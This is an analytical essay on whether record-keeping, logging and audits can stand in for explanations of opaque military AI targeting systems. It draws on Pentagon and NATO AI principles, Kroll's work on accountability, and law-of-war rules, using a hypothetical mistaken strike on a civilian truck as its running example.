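# Traceability as a substitute for explanation in military AI

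## What traceability means and where the idea came from

Traceability, in military artificial intelligence, is the ability to reconstruct from records how people built an AI system, which version ran, what input it received, what output it produced and who acted on the result. Armed forces adopted the idea because many of the systems they buy, especially neural networks trained on large datasets, produce outputs that nobody can fully explain. The United States Department of Defense made "traceable" one of its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and NATO adopted a related principle in 2021. Some computer scientists think good records, together with audits and training, can largely substitute for the missing explanations. Critics answer that a person who orders an attack needs reasons, which a log does not contain, and some of them would keep certain opaque systems out of use.

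### A mistaken strike

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a pickup truck on a road outside a town. A model trained to recognise military vehicles marks the truck as hostile, with a score of 0.91. An officer looks at the screen for half a minute and approves a strike on the truck, which is carrying a family and a water tank.

The set-up is close to how the Pentagon describes its present practice. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes American targeting doctrine, under which "a human initiates actions" in current systems, while future systems would start actions themselves and people would monitor them.

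Investigators would want to see the frames the model received, and to know which version was running and whether anybody had changed the threshold above which it marks a vehicle as hostile. They would ask whether anyone had approved the model for this region, or for targeting at all. They would also ask what else was on the officer's screen, under whose authority the officer acted, and whether other crews had already complained about water tanks. These are all questions about what happened, and somebody could have recorded each answer at the time.

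Other questions concern the model. What in the picture raised the score to 0.91: the tank, the dust or the road? Would the score have dropped without the tank? Will the model also mark the next truck like this one? A log records the picture and the score, but these questions are about how the model gets from one to the other.

Records that answer the what-questions can also help answer some of the why-questions, though. If the training data contain four hundred trucks with mounted guns and none with a water tank, the investigators can make a good guess about the cause. If they also have the exact model and the exact frame, they can paint the tank out of the picture and run the model again, a procedure known as replay. A sharp drop in the score would show that the tank mattered, but not how the model came to treat tanks that way or what else triggers the same response. Replay still gives much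 better evidence than a guess, and it can't be done without the records.

### Opacity, explanation, audit, accountability

A system is opaque when nobody can explain its individual outputs in terms a person can follow. Opacity has several causes, and they require different remedies.

Machine learning is the most familiar way that a system becomes hard to explain. A neural network turns an input into an output using numbers called parameters. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit the training examples, rather than writing its rules themselves. Nobody chose the value of a given parameter for a reason, so engineers cannot look up why it has that value.

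Scale is a separate problem. Even when people have written every rule in a 200,000-rule book, no one can follow how the rules combine on a particular input. Deep networks are also too large to follow, and no one wrote their parameters by hand. An appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the 2019 document that gave the Pentagon the word "traceable", acknowledges that only an expert can investigate a model with millions of parameters after an error. It adds that the Pentagon's own test teams will not have the expertise of the people who built the model.

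Secrecy can make a system opaque whatever technology it uses. The Defense Innovation Board cites a formula that the state of Idaho used to allot Medicaid benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The Board was unsure whether the formula was AI or ordinary arithmetic, but Idaho did not show it to the recipients. When people were able to examine it, they found flawed data, statistical errors and uneven results across groups, and in 2016 a judge ruled against the state. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity but not the other kinds. Armed forces and vendors with trade secrets have their own reasons not to disclose how a system works, so a model may be much more opaque to the officer who uses it than to the firm that sold it.

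An explanation is a statement of why a system produced a particular output, true to what happened inside it. A plausible story that does not match the computation is not an explanation, even if the officer finds it reassuring. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the defence firm Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives a hypothetical example in which submarine software cannot determine whether a fishing boat is civilian or military. A heat map laid over the picture shows that the boat's harpoon has raised the military score, and the operator can see the mistake. This is a design sketch, and real heat maps may not reflect the computation that faithfully.

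If the submarine's software saves nothing, the operator had an explanation at the time, but a month later nobody can establish what the screen showed or which model produced it. In the truck strike, every frame and version number could be on file without anyone being able to say why the score was 0.91.

An audit is an examination of a system and its records against a stated standard, by someone other than the people being examined. An auditor can ask for the logs of an opaque model, learn that none exist, and report that, so a system can be audited even if it has neither traceability nor explanations. The audit may also have no consequences for anyone, in which case accountability is missing too. Accountability is a relation between people in which one party must answer to another for conduct and can face consequences. It can exist without audits, traceability or explanations, as when a navy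 relieves a captain before anybody knows why the ship ran aground.

People in the field use the term more loosely than this. Anneken and colleagues use "traceability" to cover the user's understanding of how a result came about, the use of explanation methods (up to a point), responsibility for errors, and monitoring, auditing and logging. With a definition this broad, a demand for traceability is already a demand for explanation, so we can't ask whether traceability could replace explanation.

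### From "technical experts" to "relevant personnel"

In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to propose ethical principles for AI. The Board held public listening sessions and consulted lawyers, philosophers and human rights experts. More than twenty generals, admirals and senior civilians cross-examined the draft in another session. Defense News' *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019) reports that there was also a classified round with a red team, a group whose job is to attack a proposal. On 31 October 2019 the Board endorsed five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board could only advise, but the Pentagon, under Secretary Mark Esper, adopted all five on 24 February 2020, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Adopts Ethical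 AI Principles*.

The Defense Innovation Board explained in a footnote that it chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States and 42 other countries had approved in May 2019.

The Board defined traceability as a standard for a profession. It wanted the "AI engineering discipline" at the Department of Defense (DOD) to be advanced enough that "technical experts possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how people develop it and how it operates. The standard included auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. Four months later, the DOD announced a version that kept this list nearly word for word but required "relevant personnel", rather than technical experts, to have the understanding. It also applied the requirement to AI capabilities as the department develops and deploys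 them, rather than to the engineering discipline.

The announcement does not define "relevant" personnel or give a reason for the change. On a generous reading, the term covers the officer who approved the strike on the truck, who must therefore understand the model to some appropriate degree. But under the same wording, a programme office could decide that the relevant people are the contractor's engineers and a couple of acquisition staff.

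The Defense Innovation Board's own text gives some support to the generous reading, that the Pentagon's drafters may only have moved a demand the Board had made elsewhere into the principle on traceability. In a chapter on the Pentagon's existing values, the Board wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. Under "responsible", it added that responsibility requires "certain epistemic thresholds": a commander must have enough information about how the system behaves, and enough training, before anyone can hold her responsible for using it. MeriTalk read the new text in a similar way, summarizing it as proper training for personnel and openness about methods.

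The change of wording matters less for the dead family than it might seem, because both versions concern general knowledge of the technology, the development process and how the system operates. An officer could learn all of that on a good two-week course and still have no idea why this truck scored 0.91. Anneken and colleagues, writing five years after the adoption, still give the older "technical experts" version as the Pentagon's own.

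### The Board's measures

The Defense Innovation Board spent about two pages of its supporting document on how the Pentagon might make systems traceable. It began with software engineering, saying that defence systems were growing more complex and that the department needed the tools and practices commercial firms already had. It described its measures as "several potential avenues" and used "may" and "could" in much of the passage.

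For the development phase, the Board wanted developers to give the design method, the design documents and the data sources to the appropriate people in the department. Investigators looking into the truck model would then be able to find out what its makers had built it for and what data they had trained it on. The Board wanted to ask about the provenance of the data, meaning their documented origin and later handling, and also why and how they were collected and what they contain.

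For this the Board recommended datasheets for datasets, proposed by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A datasheet is a standard document that accompanies a dataset. The dataset's creators record their assumptions, the population they sampled, when they collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, when people should stop using it, and which uses are suitable and which "off label". The Board pointed out that the Pentagon can be both the creator and the consumer of a dataset, and so needs to know what each side wants from the document. It also mentioned model cards, which briefly state a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs in different conditions. A datasheet with the line "no civilian vehicles carrying cargo" would have helped the officer a great deal, provided that it reached someone who could act on it before the strike.

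Some systems keep learning while in use, and nobody can trace all the data they absorb. The Defense Innovation Board acknowledged this and suggested that software could instead automatically test such a system with hypothetical cases throughout its life, checking the answers for bias, brittleness and distributional shift (roughly, a mismatch between the conditions of training and those of use). The results would form a history of the system's behavior. If the truck model had been tested on the same two hundred pictures of civilian vehicles every night, a gradual rise in its scores would have shown that something had changed, and roughly when. Unlike the other measures, this testing documents how a system tends to behave, which comes closer to explaining why it does what it does than design documents can.

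After-action reviews, in which people examine a system's performance once a deployment ends, need stored data. Systems at the "tactical edge" have little weight and power to spare, so they may be unable to store it. The Board left this trade-off to future research. This gap is serious for a small drone, because the frames that the model processed are what investigators want first.

The remaining measures concern people. The Defense Innovation Board proposed logs of who has access to a system and with what authority, and for some systems, records of use that also state the purpose. A complete record of use would say who used the system, when, on what input, for what purpose and with what result. Purpose is the most valuable entry because it can show that a system is being used for something it was not tested for. Suppose engineers had tested the truck model for counting traffic near a base,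 and a targeting cell later used it. The access log would show only an authorised user with a valid password. The Board noted that another system can also be the user, since one system's output can flow into another without anybody having declared it.

### Where explanation went

None of these measures explains why a system produced a particular output, and the Defense Innovation Board did not claim that they do. It discussed explainable AI (methods for showing the logic behind a recommendation) under "reliable", as one possible way to verify that a system works. The Board argued that a decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides, can search countless options and recommend one that is effective but looks strange to people. To trust such advice, it said, people need to follow its logic, "at least in the near term".

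The Board then said that the "level of explainability or assurance" should depend on the mission, with perhaps none needed where no one's life, well-being or property is at risk, and more where lives are. A strike on a vehicle would clearly need a high level. But for cases where lives are at stake, the Board called for "a higher level of assurance" without mentioning explainability. A programme manager could meet that requirement with a longer test campaign and never explain anything. It is hard to tell whether the Board intended this omission or was just writing quickly.

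In the 2019 document, the Board wanted some traceability and some explanation. It also recommended research on making AI results reproducible, partly to ease what it called the "black box" problem. According to the appendix on testing, existing explanation methods gave non-experts only an approximate picture of a model. The stronger claim that adequate records make explanation largely unnecessary for holding people to account is not in the document. It comes from others, notably the computer scientist Joshua Kroll.

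### NATO's joint principle

NATO's 2021 AI strategy combines "Explainability and Traceability" in one of its six "Principles of Responsible Use". The principle commits the allies to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". It lists review methodologies, sources and procedures as means of achieving this, along with verification, assessment and validation by NATO or member states.

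| | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | DOD, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Traceable | Traceable | Explainability and Traceability |
| Who must understand | Technical experts | Relevant personnel | Not stated |
| Means | Auditable methods, data sources, design documents | The same | Review methods, sources and procedures; verification and validation |
| Place of explanation | Under "reliable", according to the stakes | Absent from the five principles | In the heading |

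The joint heading looks like a stronger commitment than the American one, and perhaps some allies meant it so, but the text beneath it gives that reading less support. The heading names explainability, but the means listed are similar to the Pentagon's. An ally that validated a model thoroughly and never explained one output could make a decent case that it had complied. The text also doesn't specify who should be able to understand the application. Governments can therefore cite the principle whether or not they want explanations for their officers.

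### Whether the texts still stand

NATO's principle is still in force. In October 2022, the alliance announced a review board to help put the six principles into practice (NATO, 2022). It has since revised the whole strategy in light of generative AI, updating the intended outcomes and keeping all six principles. In July 2026, the NATO Innovation Fund still included them as an appendix to its investment strategy (NIF, 2026).

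In Washington, the policy around traceability has changed more than the principle itself. The Pentagon replaced its 2018 AI strategy in November 2023, according to the GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress). It issued another in January 2026, with a section on "responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", quoted in Defense One (2026). The passages in Defense One and in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* (2026) are aimed at diversity programmes, ideological "tuning" of models and vendors' limits on military use. They do not mention record-keeping, although the slogan sounds like a repeal of the principle.

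President Trump issued NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, replacing President Biden's. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz largely agree about its substance. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Nguyen summarizes the memorandum's standard as AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with accountability resting on agency leaders and commanders. His summary does not include "traceable", though he says the memorandum also provides for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

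The DOD page that announced the 2020 principles now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be out of date. A general archive notice is poor evidence that the principles were withdrawn, and later reporting suggests they were not. In October 2026 the GAO published a review of responsible AI at the Pentagon, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* says the ethical principles still guide the department's work, along with the six tenets of a 2021 memo. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets grew out of the principles, and she was careful not to call the tenets rules.

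## The case that records are enough

Joshua Kroll has made this case most fully. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, was writing about software in general, and took his main examples from credit scoring, advertising and bail decisions. He was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and later joined the Naval Postgraduate School, where the US Navy educates officers. His argument goes roughly like this:

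1. People build software for a purpose, and they make choices and assumptions while building it.
2. Whoever fields a system has judged it fit for some purpose, even if only informally.
3. That judgement rests on reasons, and outsiders can demand the reasons and test them.
4. So an official who says that nobody can understand the system has not answered the question. The official still owes an account of why it seemed good enough to use.

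In the truck strike, somebody decided that the model could mark vehicles for attack and that a score of 0.91 was high enough. Investigators can ask that person what evidence they had for the decision. They may have relied on a trial on four thousand vehicles filmed in the same region, a vendor's slides, or nothing. None of these answers explains the score, but if the person had no evidence, investigators have found someone to blame.

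Kroll calls the claim of inscrutability a "category error" because it treats the machine as answerable for an outcome, when people designed, built and fielded it. He also objects to scholars who compare the harm from software to pollution, a side effect nobody could foresee, because he thinks the comparison excuses the failure in advance. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, and we still judge them against a standard of care. Kroll calls it "malpractice" when someone applies a learning method to data without working out what the result should capture, and the system then does harm.

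Kroll's conclusion is narrower than his paper's title suggests. He says that no system is *wholly* inscrutable, which can be true even if nobody can account for a particular output. In places he claims more, for instance that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. But he also concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand at that level, and that mathematics limits what anyone can establish by analysing software. His argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, only on people being able to question the decision to field the system.

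### Two ways of understanding a system

Kroll borrows two terms from logic. An intensional definition of a set gives the rule for membership ("positive even numbers below ten"), while an extensional definition lists the members (2, 4, 6, 8). He thinks people can understand software in both ways.

Intensional understanding comes from the system's goals and design. Investigators read the requirements, specifications and tests, and ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why. Aircraft engineers begin with invariants, properties that must always hold. If a pilot's control must always move the control surface, the engineers may fit several actuators so that one can fail without harm. In safety-critical work, they also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

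This is much harder to do for the truck model. The invariant "never mark a civilian vehicle as hostile" is easy to write down, but nobody can check it by reading the model's parameters. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, acknowledges that people use AI where they can't write the rule themselves, as in recognising objects in pictures, so the rule doesn't get the scrutiny that engineers give to rules they wrote. His remedy, which requires records of what the system did, is for an authority to review its actions afterwards and separate the acceptable ones from the unacceptable.

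Extensional understanding comes from inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll's example is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 review of COMPAS, software that scores how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. The reporters found from its outputs that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. An explanation of one person's score could not have revealed this disparity, because it is a pattern across many scores. Kroll adds that the disparity follows mathematically from local arrest rates and the design requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone.

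Another of Kroll's examples supports his position less well. A lending model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. Good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so he expects reviewers to reject the model during validation. But they can only reject it for this reason if they know that it uses clothing. That is easy when the data have a column headed "clothing". The truck model's only input is pixels, and its design documents wouldn't show that it had come to rely on water tanks. Reviewers would have to suspect the tanks first, then compare the model's scores on similar trucks with and without them.

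### What traceability requires

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll turned the general argument into a set of requirements for software. He derived them by comparing how AI policy documents from around the world word the traceability principle. He then matched the requirements to existing tools and procedures and noted where practitioners lack what they need.

Kroll's standard requires more than the ability to reconstruct events. People must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and what they wanted it for, and to explain from this why it tends to behave as it does. The records must also help people understand both the mechanical operation and the human decisions behind it. If the Pentagon had a perfect file on the truck model, but nobody could use it to explain why the model tends to score water tanks too high, the file would fall short of this standard.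 Kroll asks for a general explanation of the system's behavior, though not of each output, so anyone who cites him for the view that logs are enough leaves out a good part of the requirement.

Some of the tools and gaps already appear in Kroll's 2018 paper. His slides *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kroll, 2020) list the evidence that developers and operators should produce at each stage. The table lists these alongside the 2021 requirements.

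| What someone must be able to establish | Records and tools | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How the system worked | Inputs, outputs, decisions and logs; provenance data; tools for reproducing a run | Efficient record-keeping that also protects privacy and security |
| How people created it | Requirements, specifications, tests, acceptance criteria | Settled methods for testing machine-learning systems from the inside |
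| What it was for, and whether it was fit for that | Stated goals, invariants, assurance cases, monitoring after deployment | Ways to carry human values from requirements into a design; a standard for malpractice |

The lack of a standard for malpractice seems the most serious of these gaps. Kroll wrote in 2018 that the question of what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour was "almost entirely unexplored". A commander who fielded the truck model after a trial on two hundred vehicles could say that the trial was enough, and the investigators would have no agreed standard for judging that claim.

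More records would not supply the rule. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software agents, notes that engineering standards already define traceability ambitiously. In one definition, each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". But a person still has to judge whether an action was justified, because nothing in the traced record settles that. Kroll accepts a version of this point when he says that good audit data will not create accountability if the authorities fail to act on them.

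Explanations do not guarantee accountability either. Kroll's best evidence is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself soon after launch in June 1996, with direct losses of about $370 million. Investigators found that a subroutine had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The backup copy of the software crashed first, and the active copy crashed almost immediately afterwards because it was running the same computation. The subroutine was needed only to keep the rocket balanced on the ground, but the engineers had left it running after lift-off. Even with the failure explained in this detail, no individual or team was directly responsible in the end, because programmers, designers, test engineers and managers could each have caught the error but had each looked only at their own part. Kroll thinks clearer lines of responsibility, settled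 in advance, could have prevented that outcome. The European Space Agency did answer for the loss as an organisation, and it changed its engineering practices.

### Commanders cannot fully explain themselves

Kroll remarks in passing that we manage to govern humans without understanding how they make decisions. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Molly Kovite, a lawyer with the American Red Cross and an officer in the Army's reserve legal corps, gives the evidence that we lack this understanding.

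In one experiment she describes, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They gave plenty of reasons, such as liking the box, but none mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the picture they had rejected. They noticed the swap only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

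Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false. He later gave sensible reasons: five missiles were too few for a real attack, the warning system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and Kovite suspects that this feeling was the main influence on his judgment, though neither she nor Petrov could know that.

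Kovite's other cases ended badly. In one, in Afghanistan in 2011, American soldiers mistook a group of girls cutting grass for men building a fighting position, and a sickle for a gun. Their commander authorised an air attack. The enemy had attacked the soldiers in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this primed them to see danger. An investigator can learn about those earlier attacks from reports and radio logs, without relying on what the soldiers remember of their own reasoning.

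Armed forces hold commanders to account by examining the orders, what the commanders knew and what they did. They also listen to commanders' reasons, but don't treat them as a direct record of what happened in their brains. So accountability can't generally require an explanation of the decision-maker's inner workings, because then no officer could be held to account.

Kovite drew a different conclusion. She wanted explainable AI, and hoped that machines that could explain themselves would be easier to correct than people, provided a research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, succeeded. Her suggestion that a well-designed algorithm would have avoided the soldiers' mistake was speculation.

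The comparison also has limits that weaken the records view. Kovite notes that people can often identify what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and plausible, so an officer's testimony about why she fired has some value, and investigators can cross-examine her about it. People also have long experience of how others go wrong under stress, while a model that has learned to treat dust as a sign of a gun may fail in ways that no one thought to look for. If the officer's reason for the strike is "the model gave it 0.91", investigators need grounds for thinking that 0.91 was worth relying on.

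### What a sample of the log can show

Logs can supply such grounds. Suppose the truck model has logged 1,000 identifications of hostile vehicles. An auditor draws 100 at random, determines what each vehicle really was, and finds that the model got 10 wrong. The best single estimate of the error rate is therefore 10%, but a different random sample might have given 7% or 13%, so the auditor also needs a range.

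The Wilson method is a standard way to calculate one. For a share of errors p in a sample of n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.1 and n = 100, this gives a range of about 5.5% to 17.4%, or between 55 and 174 mistaken identifications in the whole log. If auditors used the method on many samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate.

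A commander can act on these records without knowing how the model arrived at any of its scores. If the vendor promised an error rate of 2%, she has strong evidence that the promise doesn't hold where she is using the model. If her own standard is 5%, the model has probably failed it. She can then require a second source for every identification or withdraw the model.

The sample may also show where the errors are concentrated. Suppose 12 of the 100 vehicles carried water tanks and accounted for 7 of the 10 errors. The error rate would be 58% for vehicles with water tanks (Wilson range 32% to 81%) and about 3% for the other 88 (1% to 10%). The auditor should check the pattern on a fresh sample, because anyone who looks through enough subgroups will find one that looks bad by chance. If the pattern recurs, the commander can forbid strikes on vehicles with water tanks unless another source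 confirms the target. An explanation of one score might have shown her that the water tank mattered for that truck, but not how often the model is wrong about vehicles with water tanks.

The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the log. Suppose the model marks 90% of hostile trucks as hostile, along with 5% of civilian ones. In an area with 1,000 hostile trucks and 2,000 civilian ones, it will mark 900 hostile trucks and 100 civilian ones, so a tenth of its identifications are wrong. In an area with the same 2,000 civilian trucks but only 100 hostile ones, it will mark 90 hostile trucks and 100 civilian ones, so more than half are wrong, although the model hasn't changed. The log of identifications also omits the hostile vehicles that the model missed.

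The biggest difficulty is establishing the truth about each sampled case. A hospital can often wait for a biopsy result, but in a war no one may ever visit the burnt-out truck, and a truck that the officer decided not to attack drives away. Suppose the auditor can establish the truth for only 40 of the 100 cases and finds 4 errors among them. The error rate in the sample could be as low as 4%, if the model was right about all the others, or as high as 64%, if it was wrong about all of them. An auditor who reported 10% would be assuming that the 60 unknown cases resemble the 40 known ones. They may not, because the cases that somebody checks are often the ones that led to complaints.

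Another risk is that the auditor treats the military's own label as the truth. Kovite describes how, before an American gunship struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, its crew asked whether the people below might be civilians. They were told that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. An auditor who accepted that reasoning would count those people as correctly identified and find a very low error rate.

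### What this says about one truck

A commander may well object that she has to decide about one truck, not choose a model. She can learn very little about that truck from a judgement that the system is fit for use. Even if 90% of the system's identifications are correct, its identification of this truck may be wrong.

Kroll would reply that a statement about one output is no guarantee either. Software can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people may give that explanation too much weight because of automation bias. He would rather ask whether explanations improve how well the person and the machine perform a given task together. Whether explanations accurately describe the computation is a separate question, which researchers have since tested by experiment.

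Records can also make a general judgement more specific to the case at hand. The officer looking at the water tank would be much better off with the figure of 58% than with 10%. But the more closely the auditor matches past cases to the present one (a blue pickup with a tank, at dusk, filmed from four kilometres), the fewer there are to count. The officer also has half a minute to decide, so the audit will help her only if someone has already turned it into a rule or an on-screen warning.

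The argument that records are enough is more convincing when the question is whether the institution behaved properly, and recent work on auditing supports it in that case. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as whether an AI system can be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. They use "explainability" to mean making a system's technical and decision-making processes understandable to people, often while it is running. They say that a system can be auditable without being explainable, and that audits allow formal oversight where explanations are lacking.

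They do, however, call explainability a critical contributor to effective audits and list the opacity of large models among the main obstacles to auditing. How much explanation an audit needs depends largely on the standard the auditor applies. With a good log and some ground truth, she can check an opaque model against standards such as "no more than 5% of identifications are wrong" and "someone with authority approved every version before use". If the standard is "the model identifies vehicles by their weapons and not by the road they are on", she needs to know something about how the model reaches its outputs. She can learn part of this by testing altered pictures, which is already a step towards explanation. An armed force that wants its opaque systems to pass audits therefore has a motive to write only standards that it can check from the outside.

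### Whether engineers are that disciplined

Kroll's argument also assumes that somebody wrote down the system's purpose, considered alternatives, tested the product and kept the results. For its own software, NASA requires engineers to be able to follow links from each requirement to the code and tests, and from each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. In the truck model, such links would stop at the trained network, because no identifiable set of parameters fulfils the requirement to recognise a mounted gun.

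Ordinary software teams seldom work like NASA. *ReqToCode* (2026), a paper on building traceability links into code, cites a study of 55 practitioners, who still widely saw traceability as expensive manual work. Frequent revisions kept breaking the links. The paper also notes that the usual tools let a developer delete the code that fulfils a requirement without warning. According to Verma and colleagues, people in AI development often regard documentation as optional because they work fast and on several projects at once.

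Record-keeping also changes how the people who do it behave. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals for *Accountability Capture* (2025) and found that record-keeping was widespread but that some employees resisted it. They note that software can log inputs and user actions automatically, but users usually have to supply the reasons for their actions. An officer who knows that investigators may read her reasons has some incentive to tailor them to those readers.

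Kroll wrote in 2018 that software has far more defects than other engineered products, and that popular methods of rapid development discourage people from thinking about consequences. He argues that these are choices, and that an organisation that fields a poorly documented system has chosen to make it hard to scrutinise and should answer for that. He also does not think the existing methods for accountability are complete. He co-wrote the summary of an October 2023 seminar on the subject at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where the participants agreed on a "pressing need" for more research into mechanisms that work.

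With this reply, investigators have someone to blame when the records are missing, which is useful and might make the next programme office more careful. But if nobody kept the frames from the truck strike, investigators can fault the people who decided not to store them and still not know what images the model had received.

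## The case that decisions need explanations

Audits and logs are mostly useful before a military fields a system or after a strike. An officer deciding whether to strike a truck has a picture of it, the system's score of 0.91 and perhaps an error rate from the last audit. People who demand explanations think she also needs a reason for the score that she can weigh against whatever else she knows.

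Suppose her screen shows that the model reacted to a long metal object in the back of the truck. She can look at the object, ask for a second camera angle, or remember a report that families nearby have been fetching water. If the truck turns and the object is plainly a pipe, the reason for the score no longer holds, and neither does the case for the strike. If she sees only the score, she can't test it this way because she doesn't know which facts on the road should lower it.

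An error rate doesn't fill the gap completely, since a model may pass its tests for a bad reason. If the hostile trucks in the test footage mostly drove on dirt roads and the civilian ones on asphalt, a model that had learned to recognise dirt roads would do well until the army moved it to a region where farmers use dirt roads. An auditor would probably find the fault in the log eventually, but only after strikes had killed several farmers, while a true explanation could reveal it before the first strike.

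### What the law asks about a target

The relevant rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also covers proportionality. The rules predate machine learning, so lawyers have to work out whether each one requires knowing why a system produced an output or only how reliable the system is.

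Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets. Article 52 defines these as objects that by their "nature, location, purpose or use" contribute effectively to military action, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A battle tank qualifies by its nature, but a pickup truck usually qualifies only if somebody is using it to fight or intends to. The officer therefore needs some fact about this truck, such as a mounted gun, that the label "hostile" doesn't give her.

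But she needs a fact about the truck, and an explanation describes the model. If she can see a gun in the picture, she has her reason, and it hardly matters how the model arrived at its score. The model may be her only evidence, however, if the truck is a blur at four kilometres or the system has combined radio intercepts and travel patterns that nobody could review in time. Then the only specific reason for the attack is whatever produced the model's score, and the treaty's text doesn't settle whether the fact that the model is usually right can take its place.

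Other parts of the rule fit reliability better. Article 51 prohibits means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, which concerns what a weapon does in practice. A model that was wrong about more than half of the trucks it marked might fail this test even if people could explain it well. Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a house, a school or another normally civilian object is not in military use. An audit that found a 58% error rate for vehicles with water tanks would be good evidence of doubt, at least for objects the presumption covers.

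Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, goes through these rules in *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, the academy's centre for the law of war. He thinks AI has the most promise for distinction, but he has doubts about cases where civilians take part in the fighting, because the US Navy's legal handbook says there is no agreed definition of taking part. The handbook tells combatants to decide honestly whether a civilian is doing so, using all the relevant facts available. Sullivan argues that a commander can't easily do that with facts she doesn't know.

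Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If software only counts the people within fifty metres of the target, the commander weighs the harm against the advantage herself, and she probably needs only a count with a known margin of error. If the software returns a verdict such as "acceptable", she has to know what it counted as an advantage and how much weight it gave to a life. Otherwise she is accepting somebody else's judgement without knowing how it was made. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, and Canada's that commanders must have an honest and reasonable expectation of what the attack will contribute.

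Test results are a poor substitute for reasons here, because testers need correct answers to compare the outputs with. They can sometimes visit a site and count the dead, but they cannot measure whether the deaths were excessive. They could compare the software's outputs with the judgments of a panel of experienced commanders, but this would measure only how often the two agree.

Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. Sullivan finds it hard to see how a commander can verify a target without knowing what information the system used and how the system weighed it. The duty to cancel may support his side even more strongly, because someone who doesn't know why the truck was suspicious will struggle to notice when those reasons no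 longer apply.

But the word "feasible" makes this rule depend on what is available. If an explanation is one click away and takes five seconds to read, the officer will struggle to defend not reading it. If nobody can produce one, she hasn't broken the rule by failing to consult it. Critics could still ask why the army gave her that system, since the same article requires feasible precautions in the choice of means. A lawyer can also read Article 57 as requiring an analysis before an attack without requiring a human to do it. On that reading, a machine that reliably tells mounted guns from water tanks could do some of the verifying, and its use would be judged on the evidence of its reliability.

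The fourth rule, Article 36, applies long before any attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's guide to these reviews notes that the article does not specify how to make the determination. The reviewer judges a whole system and its intended uses, much as Kroll wants investigators to, so reliability seems the natural measure.

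### Whether test results can stand in for an explanation

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, is less sure. One of the ten questions he lists in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether acceptable test results are enough if nobody knows how the system turns its data into an output. He worries that the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce a disastrous answer, as it would with the dirt roads.

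Boothby leans towards letting tests count in much of the article, though he never answers this question with a plain yes or no. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. Each state, or group of states, would set thresholds based on a system's purpose and the consequences of its failure, and testers would measure the system against them. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a decision to go to war or use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. A commander could then assume that the systems her state issues are lawful within the limits stated in their documents.

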